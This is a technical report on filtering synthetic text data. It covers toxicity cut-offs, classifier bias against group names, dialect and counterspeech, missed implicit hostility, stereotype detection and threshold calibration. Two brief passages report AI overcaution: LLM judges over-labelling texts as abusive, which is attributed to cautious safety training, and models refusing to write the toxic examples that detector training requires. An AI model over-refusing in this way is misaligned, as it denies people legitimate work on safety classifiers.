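Most published toxicity cut-offs are 0.5, often with little explanation. *SODA* (Kim, Hessel and colleagues, 2022) used a cut-off to filter 2.2 million conversations written by GPT-3.5. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that checks source texts before a generator uses them. *Optimus* deals with data for fine-tuning chatbots.

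| Pipeline | Detector | Rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Rewire API, a toxicity service | Discard above 0.5 for violence, hate or sexually explicit content | None |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, default | Detoxify, then an LLM judge | Keep below 0.1, discard above 0.5, send the rest to the judge | Saves judge calls on clear cases |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, clinical, legal or social science text | The same | Raise the lower cut-off to 0.2 | Such text discusses sensitive topics without being toxic |
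| *Optimus* | Perspective | Count as toxic from 0.5 | Earlier work did the same |

The *SODA* rule removed about 1% of the conversations. It had no category for insults, so a conversation in which two characters called each other idiots could pass. The omission may have been deliberate, because realistic conversations include arguments, but a developer who used the same rule to filter workplace messages would keep many that should fail. A second model, Canary, removed another 4.3% because they described situations that needed intervention, such as crimes and emergencies.

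*CuratorKIT* compares its cut-offs with the highest of Detoxify's six scores. It accepts a text without using the judge only if all six scores are below 0.1, and rejects a text if any score is above 0.5. The library runs its toxicity check before generation, to avoid paying for texts based on toxic sources. This check can't detect toxicity that the generator adds, so a developer would need to check the output too.

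A toxicity cut-off of 0.5, the middle of the scale, has no special meaning when the scores were normalised on half-toxic data but few of the generated texts are toxic. A score of 0.5 from one detector also isn't equivalent to 0.5 from another. Some researchers have used 0.7 with Perspective, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues describe such choices as ad hoc and often unreported. *BhashaKritika* (2025), which generated text in Indian languages, instead tuned its thresholds for sexual and other unsuitable content empirically.

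### Harmless texts that filters discard

Toxicity classifiers often learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse. In their training data, many of the comments that mention gay people, Jews or Muslims are abusive, so the names predict the label. In HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, 85% of the sentences containing any of a set of neutral terms for minority groups were labeled "hate speech". In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Fryer and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since scores dropped when LaMDA removed identities from harmless comments.

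*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services in 2024. The table shows their errors on two of the four datasets. Civil Comments contains longer comments written by people, and the abuse in them is mostly explicit. ToxiGen, from 2022, contains statements GPT-3 wrote about social groups, and the hostile ones are mostly free of slurs.

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hostile missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hostile missed |
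|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Google Cloud | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |

Averages can hide extreme results for particular groups. ToxiGen had 200 hostile and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

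To find out why harmless texts were flagged, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues read 928 of them from ToxiGen and HateXplain and estimated how much each word had contributed to the score. Neutral sentences in which a group's name seemed to be the cause made up 15% to 27% of the errors for four of the services, and 6% for Perspective. Descriptive statements made up another 9% to 35%. In 2% to 13% of cases, the researchers disagreed with the dataset's label because they thought the text was hateful.

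The audit also included a swap test similar to the one by Fryer and colleagues. The researchers replaced a minority group's name with a majority group's and compared the scores. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, while the broader term for LGBTQ+ people raised it by only 0.05. Group names generally had a larger effect in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, whose scores were already high.

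This could distort the workplace data, because a complaint probably scores higher than a compliment even without the word "gay". If a mild complaint scores 0.35 and the word adds 0.24, the total is 0.59, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would discard it. A compliment that scores 0.05 without the word would reach only 0.29 and pass. The filter would then remove negative messages about gay colleagues but keep positive ones, and a classifier trained on the rest could learn to treat the word as a sign of praise.

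Dialect causes similar errors. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective and academic classifiers flag African-American English disproportionately often. Nobody outside Jigsaw can establish whether the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments caused this in Perspective, because the company didn't document the annotation well enough. Dialect accounted for 1% to 7% of the sampled errors from the five services.

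Counterspeech, which challenges or condemns abuse, often repeats the abusive words. "Someone called our Polish colleagues idiots in the meeting, and nobody objected" is a valid negative message, but a filter may flag it because of "Polish" and "idiots". In an early test reported in VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*, Perspective correctly classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of texts that quoted or referred to hate speech to denounce it. Counterspeech made up 6% to 9% of all errors in the later audit, but a share of errors can't be compared with an accuracy rate to tell whether Perspective had improved.

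Filters also flag reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves. "Proud to be queer and proud of this team" is a friendly message, yet "queer" was among the words that contributed most to Perspective's wrong flags on ToxiGen. Knowing who is speaking would help, but a generated message has no real author. The developer could include a fictional author in the record and show the record to an LLM judge.

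LLM judges make some of these mistakes too. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) summarises tests in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 labelled too many texts as abusive, while two older models labelled too few. The researchers who ran the tests attributed the over-labelling to safety training that encourages caution. Current models may behave differently.

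Unlike a social media platform, the workplace developer already knows which group each message mentions, so the pipeline can score every message twice, once as written and once with a different group's name. If only one version passes, the name changed the result, and a person or an LLM judge can review the message. This works less well when a message refers to the group indirectly, for instance by mentioning a festival.

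### Hostility without rude words

Toxicity filters often miss hostile messages that contain no explicit insult, slur or swear word, such as "Good to see the Polish team sober this morning." These messages may matter more in generated text than in online comments, because a generator instructed not to insult anyone will probably avoid obvious abuse more reliably than implied insults.

This weakness became easy to measure with ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 hostile and harmless statements written by GPT-3 and balanced across social groups. People agreed only moderately about which statements were harmful. In the audit, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hostile ones. OpenAI's service seems to have done best, missing 33.2%, but this conflicts with its accuracy of 70.3% in the same table, which would imply that it missed about 54%.

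Toxicity filters miss hateful text written by people as well as by machines. On a dataset of real posts with implicit hostility and stereotypes, Perspective missed 55.0%, OpenAI's service 53.4% and Amazon's 25.1%. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues read 1,086 missed texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain to find out why. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" had lowered some toxicity scores. In 8% to 15% of the missed texts, the group was referred to by an unusual name that the service didn't seem to recognise. They thought 7% to 12% of the missed texts were not hateful, so the true miss rates may be somewhat lower.

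Perspective misses most hostile statements in ToxiGen partly because they score below the usual threshold. Its scores still help separate hostile statements from harmless ones. The area under the ROC curve was 82.9%, which means that a randomly chosen hostile statement scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more hostile statements but also discard more harmless ones.

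Some newer tools are much better, though the results aren't directly comparable. The hate speech in *BELLS-O* includes statements without slurs, such as a claim that wheelchair users are only pretending to be disabled. Qwen3Guard flagged 85.0% of the hate speech, OpenAI's current service 76.0% and gpt-oss-120b 74.6%. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 42.2% and ShieldGemma 2B 3.0%. All of them except OpenAI's service did worse on hate speech than on harmful prompts in general, so overall scores are a poor guide for a developer who cares mainly about hostility towards groups.

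### When toxic text is wanted

If the data will train a toxicity detector, "toxic" is one of the requested labels, so the filter should keep the insults and discard harmless texts that the generator wrote in place of toxic ones. Such texts are common because many models refuse to write abuse. Kath and colleagues also describe models that removed the offensive words when explaining why a text was toxic, even though the detector needed to learn from those words.

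Developers therefore often use generators with fewer restrictions. *AprielGuard* (2025), a project to train a guard model, used Mistral's open model Mixtral and its own uncensored models to write unsafe text. An LLM judge and keyword checks then removed refusals and safe answers. Waibl and colleagues took more care with their smaller test set. An uncensored model wrote the candidates, Claude Haiku 4.5 selected the best 40 in each category, and the researchers read these and usually kept 30. Two of the researchers approved every prompt in the final set.

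Moskovskiy and colleagues needed toxic sentences written by people as input for their rewriting models. They selected them by Perspective toxicity score, with cut-offs of 0.3 for German and 0.25 for French. They also split longer texts into sentences and dropped any sentence in which Perspective marked no toxic passage. Otherwise, a polite sentence from an abusive post could have entered the data as toxic.

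A detector used in this way passes its blind spots on to the new detector. If Perspective selected the toxic examples with its usual threshold, about three-quarters of the hostile statements in ToxiGen would be missing, and the new detector would learn mainly from abuse that Perspective already detects. ToxiGen tried to avoid this by generating some statements adversarially, to make them hard to classify, and having people check the labels. A developer with a smaller budget could have a person check only the texts that the generator was told to make toxic but the filter labels harmless. Some of these will be failed attempts, and others will contain the implicit hostility that the new detector most needs to learn.

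The harmless half of the data should include neutral mentions of the same groups, counterspeech, dialect and reclaimed slurs, because existing detectors get these texts wrong. An ordinary toxicity filter would remove many of them and leave the new detector with few examples showing that a group's name is not an insult. With a scale like the one in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, the developer could accept texts rated 1 as harmless and those rated 5 as toxic if the ratings match the requested labels, and have people read a sample of the rest.

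## Can stereotypes be detected automatically?

Current detectors can recognise short, explicit stereotypes such as "Chinese people are always good with numbers". They do much worse on ordinary prose, and a filter that checks one text at a time can't find a stereotype that only appears across many texts. Detection is difficult partly because researchers have used the word "stereotype" for several different things.

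### Four kinds of statement about a group

A stereotype is a widely held overgeneralisation about a social group. *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) divides each stereotype into four parts: the target group, a relation, an attribute, and the community that holds the belief. In "Chinese people are good with numbers", the target is Chinese people, the relation is "are", the attribute is "good with numbers", and the community might be the United States.

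An anti-stereotype is also an overgeneralisation, but one that the community wouldn't expect. Sometimes it differs from the stereotype only in the relation, such as "hate" instead of "love", so a record of just the group and the attribute would be the same for both. An anti-stereotype doesn't have to be the exact opposite of the stereotype. If people think of a group as poor, calling its members wise can be anti-stereotypical.

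| Kind of statement | Message | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | "Chinese people are good with numbers." | Generalises about the group in the expected way |
| Anti-stereotype | "Chinese people are hopeless with numbers." | Generalises about the group in an unexpected way |
| Biased judgement | "Give Mei the budget, she's Chinese." | Applies a stereotype to one person |
| Neutral statement | "Two of our Chinese colleagues are on leave." | Mentions the group without generalising |

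A neutral statement can be false. For example, Shejole and Bhattacharyya count as neutral a sentence that wrongly places the Crimean Tatars in Central Africa but does not overgeneralise.

The community matters because beliefs differ between societies. Shejole and Bhattacharyya cite research in which Arab women found a moderate amount of body fat most acceptable, while women in the United States preferred to be slender. A developer therefore has to decide which community's stereotypes the filter should look for.

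For the workplace messages, the difference between stereotypes and anti-stereotypes may not matter, because the developer probably wants neither. A filter that rejects every overgeneralisation would also be easier to build. It wouldn't need information about what a society believes, and it could work for groups missing from its training data. The difference does matter to a developer who wants anti-stereotypes as counterexamples. That developer can use an entailment model to check that they contradict the original stereotypes.

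### Why a toxicity filter misses stereotypes

A stereotype can be polite or even flattering and still affect how people treat someone. Shejole and Bhattacharyya cite psychological research in which people's expectations led others to behave in the expected way.

A stereotypical description can also be true of one person. "Mei found the error in the budget" may be accurate, but it becomes part of a stereotype if nearly every Chinese colleague in the dataset works with numbers.

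Even a pattern that is common in reality can be harmful. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) asked 247 people in the UK whether associations between social characteristics reinforced harmful stereotypes and, separately, whether those associations were frequent in real-world data. Participants tended to answer yes to both questions for the association between low income and being an immigrant.

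Language models, like toxicity filters, can mistakenly rely on whether words sound hostile. *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed which words influenced GPT-3.5 when it was asked to pick the stereotype from several options. Words such as "dangerous", "dirty" and "terrorist" made it more likely to choose an option, while "nurturing", "caring" and "athletic" made it less likely. A model that relies on such words would tend to miss a positively worded stereotype such as "Women are so caring, let Anna handle the complaints".

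### Detectors trained on flawed benchmarks

Two small stereotype classifiers are publicly available. One was trained on MGSD, a 2023 dataset of 51,867 examples. The other comes from HEARTS, a 2024 project that added sentences about nationality and LGBTQ+ people to MGSD to create EMGSD.

MGSD took its examples from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks that test whether a language model assigns higher probability to stereotypical text. Each StereoSet item is either a context with three possible continuations or a sentence with a blank and three words to fill it. One option is stereotypical, one is anti-stereotypical and one is unrelated. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of sentences, and in each pair one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. A filter, by contrast, has to decide whether a single text contains a stereotype, with no other text to compare it with.

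The benchmarks also contain many faulty examples. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues described the problem in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), which found ambiguous and unrealistic items and no precise definition of what the benchmarks were supposed to measure. Shejole and Bhattacharyya built on that work and listed further defects in StereoSet:

| Defect | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups at once | A painter from Spain is "moody and very creative" | The stereotype could be about painters or about Spaniards |
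| A place instead of people | People visit Britain "for the rain and fish and chips" | This describes a country, not its inhabitants |
| Wrong group | "Brahmin is a country in the middle east" | Brahmins are a social class in India, and the writer may have meant Bahrain |
| Changed group | The anti-stereotype to "males like to fish" is that some girls do too | It says nothing about males |
| Unrelated text | A sentence about a man and a mirror, followed by a claim about Asians | The claim has nothing to do with the stated target |

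Neither benchmark contains neutral sentences that mention a group. A detector trained on them may therefore learn to treat a group's name as a sign of a stereotype, much as toxicity classifiers learn to treat it as a sign of abuse.

### The StereoDetect test

To avoid these problems, Shejole and Bhattacharyya built a dataset called StereoDetect. They selected usable examples from StereoSet and rewrote them as explicit statements about a group. For example, a muddled sentence about creepy people in the movie business became a generalisation about film producers. They also took neutral facts about the same groups from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o produce false versions. GPT-4o also reversed stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people to make anti-stereotypes. Three annotators checked the neutral statements and the reversed stereotypes.

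The researchers then trained Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, on StereoDetect and compared it with the two earlier detectors on 1,850 test sentences. The table gives the F1 score for recognising stereotypes and the macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for all the classes:

| Detector | Macro-F1 | F1 for stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on MGSD | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| HEARTS, trained on EMGSD | 0.63 | 0.50 |
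| Trained on StereoDetect | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Some of the earlier detectors' mistakes are hard to defend:

| Sentence | MGSD detector | HEARTS detector | StereoDetect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, my dog is cute." | Stereotype | Not a stereotype | Neutral |
| "Humans eat food." | Stereotype | Stereotype | Neutral |
| "Man went to the mosque." | Stereotype | Stereotype | Other |
| "Not all Muslims are violent." | Stereotype | Stereotype | Neutral |
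| "Asians are good at math." | Anti-stereotype | Stereotype | Stereotype |

A filter that flags "Man went to the mosque" would probably also discard many harmless workplace messages about Muslim colleagues.

The comparison favours the new model because it was trained on sentences like those in the test. Shejole and Bhattacharyya acknowledge this advantage but argue that the gap is too wide for it to be the main explanation. However, there are other reasons to think the gap overstates the difference between the models.

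The macro-F1 scores cover different tasks. The researchers merged the five StereoDetect classes into three for the MGSD detector and two for HEARTS, but the 0.95 is the same score they report for all five. The F1 scores for stereotypes are easier to compare, but they depend on how stereotypes are defined. The test includes 372 biased statements, many of them judgements about individuals, which StereoDetect doesn't count as stereotypes. The earlier detectors learned from data that doesn't make this distinction. A detector that flagged all 376 stereotypes in the test, all 372 biased statements and nothing else would have an F1 of (2 × 376)/(2 × 376 + 372), or 0.67. For the workplace messages, flagging biased judgements would be an advantage, because the developer wants to discard those as well.

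The new model may also have learned shortcuts. Many neutral sentences came from Wikipedia, so the model could have recognized them by their style. For sexual orientation, it separated stereotypes from anti-stereotypes perfectly, but the stereotypes were negative and the anti-stereotypes positive, so a detector could have got the same result from sentiment alone.

StereoDetect also covers few groups. Its only stereotypes about religious groups concern Muslims and Brahmins, and it has none about Chinese or Polish people. Shejole and Bhattacharyya recommend that a detector identify the group first and give no label if its training data didn't include that group. This may be too strict, because their model correctly labelled the sentence about Asians and maths even though "Asians" was not among its target groups.

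Small models did badly when the researchers prompted them without training them. They tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters, with and without examples and step-by-step reasoning. Their macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.55, and Mistral 7B recognised almost no anti-stereotypes in two of its three tests. Mistral called "Historians are athletic" a neutral statement, while Llama 3.1 8B called "Males are weak and can't pick anything up" a common stereotype. Training made a much larger difference than size. RoBERTa-large, a much smaller and older model, reached a macro-F1 of 0.91 after training on StereoDetect.

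### Detection in ordinary prose

Most of the sentences in these tests are short and explicit, such as "Guitarists are rigid". Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, tested detectors on 237 sentences from StereoSet, after removing the anti-stereotypes and known faulty items, and on 134 sentences from news, web pages and Wikipedia. They also built their own detector, which works in several steps:

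1. A word list finds sentences that mention a relevant group.
2. A small language model decides whether each of these sentences might contain a stereotype.
3. A larger model describes the wording of the possible stereotypes, such as how general the claim is and whether it is positive or negative.
4. A formula converts this description into a score from 0 to 1 for the strength of the stereotype.
5. The filter removes sentences above a threshold.

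The table shows the macro-F1 of each detector:

| Detector | StereoSet | Real-world sentences |
|---|---|---|
| HEARTS | 91.4% | 55.7% |
| Görge and colleagues, without the strength score | 91.9% | 65.6% |
| Görge and colleagues, with the strength score | 91.4% | 72.0% |
| Perspective, identity attack score | 77.3% | 63.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.7% | 53.8% |

HEARTS's score fell by more than a third. The model was trained partly on StereoSet, so the first result was probably too high. The second may be too low for typical text, because the researchers chose sentences on which the detectors agreed to varying degrees. The results for Perspective and the strength score also use the thresholds that worked best on each set.

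The strength score helped because the second step flagged too many sentences. But in a further check of 150 sentences about age that the second step had flagged, the best macro-F1 was only 60.1%. The detector handled negation especially poorly, so it might discard a sentence such as "It's nonsense that older colleagues can't learn new software".

The word list also misses groups that the text refers to by unusual names. The detector reads one sentence at a time, so it can miss a stereotype when the group and the generalisation are in separate sentences. Görge and colleagues give the example "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers". A workplace developer could avoid this second problem by checking whole messages, since they are short.

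When Görge and colleagues applied their filter to a whole text collection, it removed 2.6% of the sentences mentioning gender, 3.4% of those mentioning age and 7.8% of those mentioning religion. Either the sentences about religion contained more stereotypes or the filter made more mistakes on them. A developer who found such a difference in the workplace data would have to read a sample of the rejected messages to learn the cause.

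A detector's output can look more precise than it is. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) describes a tool that marks stereotypical sentences in generated personas (descriptions of fictional people), with a probability and an explanation written by GPT. Some of the classifications made no sense. The study also used the detector to compare two systems, which had average stereotype probabilities of 34.9% and 33.6%. The difference was statistically significant across 864 pairs of responses, but so small that a slight bias in the detector could have caused it.

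### Are larger LLM judges better?

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one task, the model read a single text and decided whether it was biased. In another, it chose the least biased of several options. These are some of the F1 scores on items about gender:

| Model | Judging one text | Choosing between options |
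|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Choosing between options is easier than judging a single text, so a high score on a multiple-choice benchmark is only weak evidence that a model would work well as a filter.

Qwen3 8B's high score for judging single texts is probably misleading. When the researchers added "White" or "Black" to the people in the gender items, none of its verdicts changed. This would happen if it called every text biased, and a filter that did so would discard the entire dataset. If about 80% of the texts were labelled biased, a model that flagged everything would have an F1 of 2 × 0.8/(1 + 0.8), or 0.89, which is what Qwen3 8B scored.

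The other judges were often inconsistent. Adding a race was not supposed to change the correct answer, but adding "White" turned 52% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts on these items into wrong ones. Adding "Black" turned 33% of the correct verdicts wrong but corrected 47% of the wrong ones. One explanation is that the model flags a text more readily if it mentions Black people. A filter with this tendency would discard more harmless messages about Black colleagues and keep more stereotypes about white colleagues.

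The test items came from CrowS-Pairs and two other older benchmarks, so some of the stored answers may be wrong, and a judge that disagreed with them may have been right. The models were also not the most capable available in 2026, and newer ones may be more accurate.

Le Jeune and colleagues tested 23 models, including some stronger ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a related question. The models rated how harmful 1,580 associations were, such as the one between being Jewish and working in finance. The average ratings of the models and of the human participants had a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean that both groups ranked the associations in the same order.

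The disagreements varied by topic. On a five-point scale, the models rated associations involving religion, immigration, age, education or income as less harmful than people did, by 0.13 to 0.31 points on average. They rated those involving gender as slightly more harmful, by 0.12 points. The pattern was similar for models from American, European and Chinese companies, so a panel of judges from different providers would probably share it. All of the human raters lived in the UK and about 90% were white, so their ratings were not a neutral standard either.

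A developer could test a judge on a few hundred human-labelled messages that include neutral mentions and flattering stereotypes of every group in the dataset. A judge that flags too much would flag the neutral mentions, and one that only detects hostile words would miss the flattering stereotypes.

### When the group has to be obvious

A prompt can encourage stereotypes by requiring the text to make a person's group clear. If the text can name the group, one word is enough, as with "Sikh" in "Our Sikh colleague Harpreet fixed the printer". But if the prompt forbids naming the group and still requires readers to recognise it, the generator has to use other clues, and the clearest are often stereotypes.

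The result can be a caricature, meaning a description that reduces a person to a few exaggerated features. An attribute filter can make this more likely:

| Message | Likely attribute score | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| "Harpreet fixed the printer again." | Low | No |
| "Our Sikh colleague Harpreet fixed the printer again." | High | No |
| "Like a true Sikh warrior, Harpreet adjusted his turban and defeated the printer." | Very high | Yes |

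If the pipeline keeps the messages with the highest attribute scores, it will favour caricatures, just as it would favour exaggerated dialect. Accepting every message that passes the attribute check, regardless of how high it scored, is safer. The developer can also let the prompt name the group openly, so that the generator doesn't have to signal it through clothing, food or personality.

Caricatures are hard to detect in single texts because each detail may be harmless or complimentary. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky addressed this in *Marked Personas* (2023) by comparing many texts. According to Le Jeune and colleagues' summary, a model describes people from different groups, and the method compares how often words appear in these descriptions with how often they appear in descriptions of a reference group that society treats as the default. In the workplace data, "resilient" might appear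 in 20% of positive messages about Black colleagues and in 2% of those about white colleagues. Each message would be a compliment, but together they would reduce Black colleagues to one trait. The original study covered only race and gender, in English, and someone must choose the reference group in advance.

Generated people can also be too similar to each other. Le Jeune and colleagues cite a study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) with 3,200 participants and 16 identities. In that study, models misrepresented groups and understated the differences within them, even when their output matched the group's average. A filter that checks for forbidden statements can't detect this lack of variety.

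### Stereotypes that no single text contains

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 stories about nurses and 1,000 about engineers. The stories are friendly and contain no generalisations. The main character is a woman in 950 of the nurse stories and in 50 of the engineer stories:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Engineers | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

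A stereotype filter should keep all 2,000 stories, because there is nothing wrong with a story about a woman who is a nurse. But a model trained on them could learn that nurses are women and engineers are men. Görge and colleagues distinguish these implicit stereotypes, which can be measured only across a dataset, from explicit ones in individual sentences.

Counting women and men in the whole dataset wouldn't reveal the problem. Görge and colleagues measure how unequally a dataset represents *M* groups with the score

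½ Σ |*pᵢ* − 1/*M*|,

where *pᵢ* is the share of mentions that refer to group *i*. For the 2,000 stories the score is 0, or perfect balance. For the nurse stories alone it is ½(0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two groups. The developer therefore has to look at gender and occupation together.

*StereoTales* does this with association tests, which work on any pair of characteristics:

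1. The researchers combine 79 characteristics, such as "Jewish" or "retired", with 36 situations, such as a job interview. This gives 2,844 prompts in each of ten languages.
2. A model writes a story of about 200 words for each prompt.
3. Three small language models read each story and extract the main character's other characteristics. The majority decides, and without clear evidence the answer is "unknown".
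4. For each pair of characteristics, such as religion and occupation, a program counts the combinations in a table like the one above and tests whether one depends on the other.
5. If the dependence is strong enough, the program looks for the specific combinations that are too frequent.

Steps 4 and 5 use versions of Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a table at least this uneven would be if the two characteristics were unrelated and the totals stayed the same. For the nurses and engineers, this probability is practically zero. Because the program runs many tests, it applies stricter limits to avoid reporting chance patterns.

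In a very large dataset, even a difference between 50% and 51% can be statistically significant, so the program also measures how strong the association is. For the whole table, it uses Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The nurse and engineer table has a V of 0.90, above the minimum of 0.3 that Le Jeune and colleagues require for a table of this size.

For a single combination, the program uses the lift:

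Lift(*a*, *b*) = P(*b* given *a*) / P(*b*).

Among the nurses, 95% are women, compared with 50% in the whole dataset, so the lift is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Le Jeune and colleagues keep only combinations with a lift of at least 2, so their rule would miss this one. It would be a poor rule for this dataset in general, because the lift can never exceed 1/P(*b*), which is 2 if half of all characters are women. The rule works better for rarer characteristics. If 30% of the workplace messages about Polish colleagues mention manual work, compared with 10% of all messages, the lift is 3. For gender, a developer could instead look at the difference between the percentages, here 95% and 5%.

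The results also depend on the accuracy of the extraction in step 3. In a manual check of 30 stories, the extraction agreed with the human answer for 86.5% of the characteristics, contradicted it for 4.8% and gave "unknown" for the rest. If the extraction missed women more often in stories about engineers than in those about nurses, it could exaggerate the association between gender and occupation.

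### What association tests find

Le Jeune and colleagues applied the tests to about 650,000 stories by 23 models. They found 1,580 different associations and counted an association as harmful if its median human rating was at least 4 out of 5. Each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, even though some had almost perfect scores on older bias benchmarks. More capable models did not do better. All 23 models associated non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries. In 12 models, characters who worked in business, finance or law were disproportionately likely to be Jewish.

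The prompt probably made some of these associations more likely. It called for stories that revealed many details about the character's background, such as religion, income and health, so the models had to specify details they might otherwise have left out. Developers who want varied and realistic characters often write similar prompts.

The models produced somewhat fewer harmful associations when the prompt forbade stereotypical depictions, but not when it asked for diverse and inclusive characters. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten prompt languages, so a developer who generates data in several languages should test each one separately.

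The test doesn't show which proportions are right, so developers have to choose them. Most nurses are women, so a developer who wants realistic stories might accept 85% female nurses but not 95%. One who wants a classifier to ignore gender might aim for 50% women in every occupation. Görge and colleagues suggest replacing the equal shares in their score with real population figures where that suits the purpose.

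The workplace developer controls the combination of group and sentiment, but the generator produces the other details. It might make colleagues from one group mostly cleaners and those from another mostly accountants. To check for this, the developer could have a language model extract the job from each message and compare the jobs across groups.

### Correcting an association

Correcting an association by discarding individual texts can remove most of the data. To make the nurse stories half female by discarding alone, the developer would have to remove 900 of the 950 stories about women, leaving only 100 stories in total.

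Another option is to change the woman in 450 of the stories to a man, but simple word replacement often goes wrong. Görge and colleagues had a person check 100 sentences for each method and characteristic. For gender, simple replacement changed 40% of the sentences correctly, compared with 77% for a method in which a language model chose the words and checked the result. For religion, the figures were 6% and 46%. Gender is easier to change because many sentences mention it only through a pronoun, while people seldom mention a religion unless it matters to the content.

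Preventing the association before generation is usually better. The developer can draw the gender and the occupation independently and specify both in the prompt, so that about half of the nurses are men. But the generator may still give the male and female nurses different ages, incomes or personalities, so the developer should run the association tests again on the new stories.

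## How is a threshold chosen?

Many developers never choose a threshold, because their software sets it to 0.5 by default. *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function*, a page in the documentation for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives 0.5 as the default for classifiers that output probabilities and warns that it may not suit the task. Most published toxicity cut-offs are also 0.5.

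The default threshold of 0.5 makes sense for a classifier that only has to be right as often as possible, because such a classifier should always pick the more probable of two classes. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy and therefore use this threshold implicitly. For a filter, 0.5 is the best threshold only if the scores are real probabilities and a bad text harms the dataset as much as a good one helps it, and usually neither condition holds.

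Some pipelines also assign 0.5 to texts that have no score. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) used LLM judges to rate answers from 0 to 1, and recorded a score of 0.5 when a judge's reply contained no readable number. For one judge, this happened in up to 21% of replies. A filter that keeps every text scoring at least 0.5 would accept all the answers given this default score.

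### Are the scores probabilities?

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the predictions are right. For example, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). A developer can test this with a reliability table. People check a random sample of generated texts. The developer then groups these texts by score and compares each group's average score with the share that people found correct.

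This table shows invented results for 500 workplace messages, of which 425 (85%) have the right label. The score is the probability that a classifier assigns to the requested label.

| Score | Messages | Average score | Correctly labelled | Share correct | Average score after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 30 | 0.20 | 12 | 40% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 10 | 50% | 0.57 |
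| 0.7 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 13 | 65% | 0.68 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.85 | 22 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 400 | 0.98 | 368 | 92% | 0.93 |

The classifier is overconfident. An average score of 0.98 implies that 8 of the 400 messages in the bottom row have the wrong label, but 32 do. The expected calibration error, which is 7.5% here, is the average gap between the score and the share correct, with each row weighted by its number of messages.

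That figure is realistic. Guo and colleagues tested image and document classifiers, and most had calibration errors of 4% to 10%. The networks were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that LLM judges are also poorly calibrated, with stated confidence significantly higher than their accuracy. The scores can also be so close together that a threshold hardly separates them. In *AutoMalDesc* (2025), where LLMs labelled computer scripts as harmful or harmless, most of the probabilities were close to 1.

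Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct overconfidence. It converts each score *s* to log-odds, divides by a number *T* (the temperature), and converts the result back to a score between 0 and 1:

log(*s*′/(1 − *s*′)) = log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) / *T*.

If *T* is greater than 1, every score moves towards 0.5. The developer picks the *T* that makes the human labels in the sample most probable. The last column of the table uses a *T* of 1.5, which lowers the calibration error from 7.5% to about 2%. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling lowered the error from 6.63% to 1.84% for film-review sentiment and from 8.02% to 4.11% for newsgroup posts. It didn't help with a set of Reuters articles, where the error was already below 1%.

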